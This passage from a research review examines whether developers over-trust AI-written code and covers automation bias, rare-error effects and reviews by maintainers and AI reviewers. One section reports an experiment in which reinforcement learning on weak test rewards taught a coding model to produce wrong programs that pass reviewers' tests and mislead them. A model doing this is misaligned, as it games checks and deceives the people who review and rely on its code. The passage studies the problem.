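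The AI label had no detectable effect on how engineers at Microsoft rated the code or its author, so the study found no sign that reviewers deferred to AI or distrusted it. The study was large enough to rule out a penalty as big as the one in an earlier experiment at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty in that experiment came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves, whereas 98% of the Microsoft participants used it to write code.

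Engineers rated identical code lower on quality, readability and security when they thought a junior engineer had written it. This bias didn't vary significantly with the reviewer's own seniority, so senior reviewers weren't clearly immune to it.

This is good evidence that the label doesn't change reviewers' opinions of the code, but weaker evidence about whether it affects how well they catch errors. Butler and colleagues analysed ratings and the number of comments, not whether reviewers found the planted bugs. A reviewer could give two pieces of code the same score and still read one less carefully. Some reviewers may also have overlooked the label, which was part of a short message above the code. In a sample of the written feedback, reviewers mentioned AI in 12% of reviews with the AI label and 3% of those without it.

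The label also described a person who had used AI, and reviewers may react differently to a patch that an AI agent submits by itself. When a senior engineer submits AI-written code under their own name, the engineer's job title could make reviewers more lenient, whatever they think of the AI.

### When an AI has already reviewed the code

Reviewers may be more inclined to follow an AI that comments on code than one that helped write it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, with a median of ten years of programming experience. The developers reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. They reviewed some programs alone and others starting from a review by GPT-4, whose comments they could keep, edit or delete.

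On average, the developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 had raised. They listed more problems when they had GPT-4's review than when they worked alone (11.8 against 7.7), but the extra ones were mostly minor. The median share of planted problems they found was 50% either way.

GPT-4's reviews already included 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had kept those and searched for the remaining 58% as successfully as they did alone, they would have found about 71% of the problems, more than they actually did.

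That calculation assumes that the AI and the developers tend to find different problems. If both mainly find the easy ones, combining them helps less. But the developers who started from GPT-4's review also seem to have searched less. Across all the programs, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for reviewers who worked alone, and they mostly stayed near the lines GPT-4 had flagged.

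One program was supposed to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16), but its code used base 8, and GPT-4 missed this serious bug. A reviewer who starts from GPT-4's comments has nothing directing them to that line, and the list of other problems can give the impression that somebody has already checked the whole program.

This pattern fits automation bias, but it might not be specific to AI. Nobody in the experiment started from a review they believed a person had written, and a colleague's comments might have narrowed their search just as much. The experiment also can't show that the developers were wrong to keep so many of GPT-4's comments, since many were valid. When the researchers told developers that a review listing every planted problem was machine-generated, the developers usually kept all of it, which was the right decision.

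Years of experience didn't significantly affect how many planted problems people found. In the regression, ten more years of experience multiplied the odds of finding a problem by about 0.84, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.30. The true interval is probably wider, because each person judged several problems. Even so, experience probably didn't help much with these programs. Tufano and colleagues chose programs that any seasoned developer could easily understand, so nobody could benefit from knowledge of a large system, which takes years to build up. They also didn't test whether experienced developers followed the AI less.

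### How much of this would happen without AI

Developers miss many errors even when no AI is involved. In the experiments by Braz and colleagues, between 35% and 97% of reviewers missed each flaw when nobody had mentioned security. The professionals in the GPT-4 experiment missed half of the planted problems when they worked alone. In the study by Oh and colleagues, nine of the ten developers with no AI tool wrote code open to SQL injection. Most of the security specialists in that study knew about the risks but prioritized getting the code to work. In the lab study from before ChatGPT on which Yardim and colleagues based theirs, no student stored passwords securely unless the researchers asked them to.

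A senior developer who approves a flawed AI patch might well have approved the same patch from a colleague, so the approval alone doesn't show that trust in AI was the cause.

AI can increase the number of security flaws that reviewers miss even if they are no more careless. Suppose a reviewer misses 80% of security flaws, and 5% of patches contain one. With 200 patches a year, eight flaws get through. If AI doubles the number of patches and nothing else changes, 16 get through. Reviewers with twice as many patches to read would probably also spend less time on each.

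The best way to measure deference would be to give reviewers identical flawed code, tell half of them that an AI wrote it, and count how many in each half find the flaw. Including correct code would show whether the label changed how well reviewers tell flawed code from correct code, or only how readily they reject code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026), a paper on reviewing AI-written code, still listed reviewers' automation bias and fatigue as subjects for future controlled studies.

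### What a team can do

A team that relies on senior reviewers should tell them when it wants them to check for security flaws. The instruction takes almost no effort and had the largest effect in these experiments. However, participants saw it only once, before a single review, and reviewers who see it above every patch may stop noticing it. The experiments also didn't measure how many false alarms it caused, so a team should watch whether its reviewers start rejecting more good code.

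A reviewer can also ask the author to make the code secure. In the freelancer study, some developers had no instructions at first and submitted code that stored passwords in plain text. When they were then asked to make it secure, they usually produced much better code, and the group's average security score rose from 1.3 to 5.2 out of 7. But some authors will sincerely reply that Base64 is encryption, so somebody has to be able to judge the answer.

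Code that handles passwords, for example, should therefore go to someone who has worked on password security, even if a colleague has more years of experience. Automatic scanners can catch many known flaws, such as the use of MD5, because they run the same checks every time. A missing check for negative numbers is harder to catch with a scanner, because whether the check is needed depends on what the number is for. For flaws like this, practice at inventing attacks would probably help reviewers more than another list of rules.

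If the team uses an AI reviewer, senior developers should write down their own comments before they read the AI's. Tufano and colleagues suggest this order, though they didn't test it. It still makes sense now that AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4 was. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI reviewer caught 72% of a set of known bugs in open-source projects within its first five comments. But AI reviewers did worse on large changes, on bugs that require knowledge of code outside the change, and on companies' private code. In these cases, a senior developer who knows the system has the most to add, and following the AI's comments is most likely to lead them away from the bug.

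## Whether results from older models hold for current ones

Experiments with older models are a poor guide to how many errors developers accept today, because current assistants make fewer errors. The errors that remain may be harder to catch because they are rare and look more convincing. Most of the evidence for this comes from studies of visual search and one experiment with students.

Even new papers can report results from older models, because research takes time to publish. Mousavi and colleagues published their study in July 2026, but GPT-4o was the latest model available in Copilot when they ran it. Two studies of professionals, one by Jost and colleagues and one by Bappy and colleagues, used more recent models. Most of the other user studies used assistants from 2022 to 2024 or even older repair tools.

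### Fewer wrong patches to accept

The number of errors that get into the code depends on three things:

accepted errors = patches reviewed × share that are wrong × wrong-acceptance rate

A better model can lower the second number while raising the third. These figures are invented:

| | Patches | Wrong | Wrong-acceptance rate | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older assistant | 100 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
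| Newer assistant | 100 | 5 | 80% | 4 |

The reviewer is twice as likely to accept a wrong patch from the newer assistant, but accepts only a fifth as many in total because that assistant produces far fewer. Even a reviewer who approved everything would accept only five wrong patches.

More code could cancel some of this gain. Shen and colleagues cite a study of 806 open-source projects in which lines of code added rose by 281% in the first month after they adopted an AI agent, though the increase faded after two months. If the number of patches in the example rose as much, about 15 errors would get through with the newer assistant instead of four. Even the four errors could do more harm than the 20 if nobody notices them for a year.

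A reviewer who accepts 80% of wrong patches may not be over-trusting the AI. Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 1 and considers a missed error five times as harmful as a needless rejection. If 5% of patches are wrong, this reviewer does the least harm by accepting about 80% of the wrong patches and 97% of the right ones. If half the patches are wrong, the same reviewer should accept fewer than 2% of the wrong ones and 13% of the right ones. The best wrong-acceptance rate changes a great deal with the quality of the AI, even when the reviewer's ability to tell right patches from wrong ones stays the same.

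### Rare errors are easier to miss

People searching images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag, miss it more often when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to this "low-prevalence effect" in 2005. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

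*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity hardly changed. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, so the true average is probably lower. The professionals in these studies, radiologists and airport screeners, didn't differ reliably from novices.

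If code review works the same way, even experienced reviewers will become more lenient as AI errors become rarer. But that is an inference from a rather different task. Screeners look for a known kind of object, while reviewers have to work out what the code should do, and can run it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also notes that the effect sometimes comes from a habit of pressing the "nothing there" key. Such a habit is less likely when someone spends ten minutes on each decision, though a developer who clicks "approve" thirty times a day may have one too.

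Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. In an experiment they describe, rarity made both novices and experts less ready to report cancerous blood cells, but only if they got feedback. Reviewers seldom learn promptly whether a patch they approved was wrong, so the effect may be weaker for them than in the laboratory.

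Wrong output was common in many of the older experiments. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight questions that Kabir and colleagues gave their participants, and in one of the repair-tool experiments four of every five patches were wrong. If reviewers are more lenient when errors are rare, those studies understate the share of wrong patches that people would accept from a current model. Repeating them with realistic error rates would require many more reviews, since a participant would have to review 400 patches to see 20 wrong ones at a rate of 5%.

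Teams could try a remedy from visual search. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers interrupted a long search for rare targets with a short burst of common ones, and gave people feedback on how they did in the burst. People were then more willing to report targets when these became rare again. Teams could similarly have developers review an occasional batch of patches, many of them known to be wrong, and afterwards tell them which ones were wrong. This might not work well, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn even in visual search.

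### Wrong programs that pass the reviewer's tests

Training can also make errors more convincing. AI developers often train language models on people's ratings of their output, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters can reward only what looks right to them, so a model may learn to produce work that looks right but is wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with a small coding model that has long been superseded. In a pilot, people who checked a program usually wrote only two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded the model, in place of human approval, whenever its program passed the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests for each problem. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students then judged programs from before and after this training. All were experienced in Python,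 and some had done competitive programming. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

The students approved 29.6% of the wrong programs from the original model and 47.9% of those from the trained model, which was barely better at solving the problems. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the higher approval rate.

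Greater leniency doesn't explain it either. After the training, the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points and their error rate by 14.4. If the share of correct programs stayed about the same, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. The published rates imply that the students approved roughly 62% of the correct programs both times, and that their d' fell from about 0.9 to about 0.4. The training therefore made right and wrong programs harder to tell apart, whereas rarity seems to change how strict people are.

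The students' explanations suggest why. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but the trained model's could pass every test the student wrote. One passed four of a student's tests but only 27% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer obvious risks, such as reading past the end of a list. Their logic was more tangled, so students relied more on testing than on reading. These programs fooled students even though they were harder to read, whereas the pessimists worry about neat, conventional code.

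When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for passing every test, it solved more problems, and the share of wrong programs that people approved rose far less. The danger therefore depends on how closely the training reward matches correctness, and weak automated tests can cause it even without human raters. The experiment doesn't show how often today's assistants mislead people this way. It also didn't compare evaluators of different skill levels, so professionals might have noticed more of the errors.

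### What project maintainers rejected

Highly experienced reviewers reject many AI patches. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The patches addressed issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports and requests in open-source projects. METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from an AI.

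The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' disagreement with past decisions, because they approved only 68% of the human patches. For example, a 34% approval rate for a model's patches would count as 50%.

The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't fix the issue, broke other code, or were poorly written, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's standards. The balance of these reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its test-passing patches that didn't do what the issue asked. With Claude Opus 4, fewer patches failed the tests and more were rejected for poor code quality alone. The next improvement was mainly in code quality.

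A high rejection rate doesn't show that experts avoid over-trusting AI, because it doesn't measure how many wrong patches they accepted. If 20 of 100 patches are wrong and maintainers reject 50, they might have caught all 20, or only ten along with 40 right ones, which is what tossing a coin would produce on average. METR had no independent record of which test-passing patches were wrong. The setting was also artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks and the AI couldn't revise its work after feedback.

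The study shows how a better model could produce more plausible but wrong patches. On the same 95 issues, 30 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's patches passed the tests, compared with 63 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. If a fifth of each model's passing patches were wrong, the total number of wrong patches would fall from 71 to about 45, but the number of wrong patches that passed the tests would rise from 6 to about 13. Reviewers benefit only if a smaller share of the passing patches is wrong.

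### What AI reviewers let through

The 55 wrong patches in the November 2026 study by Shen and colleagues are of this kind. AI agents wrote them for Django, a Python framework for websites. Their faults were mostly narrow. The AI reviewers made 293 findings when they rejected patches, including some correct patches. Of these findings, 129 concerned faulty logic and 20 concerned larger defects such as missing functionality. A typical wrong patch may therefore handle the reported case but fail on a closely related one.

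The reviewers were three Claude 5.5 models, each at three levels of effort. They could read the surrounding code and run their own tests, but they still accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the 35 correct ones, depending on the model and effort. Many of the wrong patches they accepted had debatable labels. At high effort, the strongest model, Opus, accepted 17 of the 32 patches that may not break any requirement of the issue, but only one of the six that clearly do.

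We can't use these rates to estimate people's, but they matter to human reviewers because many teams now have an AI review each patch first. If about 17 in 100 incoming patches are wrong, about 9% of those that Opus passes at high effort would be wrong. The person who reviews next would see errors about half as often, and each one would already have got past a capable reviewer. That could make people more lenient, but the team would probably still gain. Fewer than eight wrong patches would be left, so even a person who approved all of them would let in slightly fewer errors than someone who reviewed all 100 patches without the AI and missed half of the wrong ones.

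It would help to read the AI's comments as well as its verdict. At high effort, Opus passed 25 wrong patches, and in 14 of those reviews its feedback described the defect. Perhaps it judged that the defect didn't matter. A developer who knows what the software is for could overrule it, while one who sees only "pass" has no reason to look. (Language models did this classification of the feedback, and no person checked it.)

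### Less practice at finding errors

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory from developers' comments about their work. The pessimistic part of the theory is that large volumes of AI code lead to shallower reviews, developers learn less from reviewing, and their later reviews get worse. But one developer thought that reviewing AI code "develops a critical eye for subtle bugs". These are opinions, but measurements are ambiguous too. Shen and colleagues cite data from over 10,000 developers in which the time spent reviewing each change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. The increase might reflect greater care, or just longer and more confusing changes.

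Better models could also slow reviewers' learning by making mistakes rarer. In the earlier invented example, a reviewer approved ten security flaws a year and heard about one every two years. If a better assistant cut that to one flaw a year, the reviewer would hear about one every twenty years. Senior developers who learned to spot such flaws in code written by people may keep some of that skill, but today's juniors would have far fewer chances to learn it on the job.
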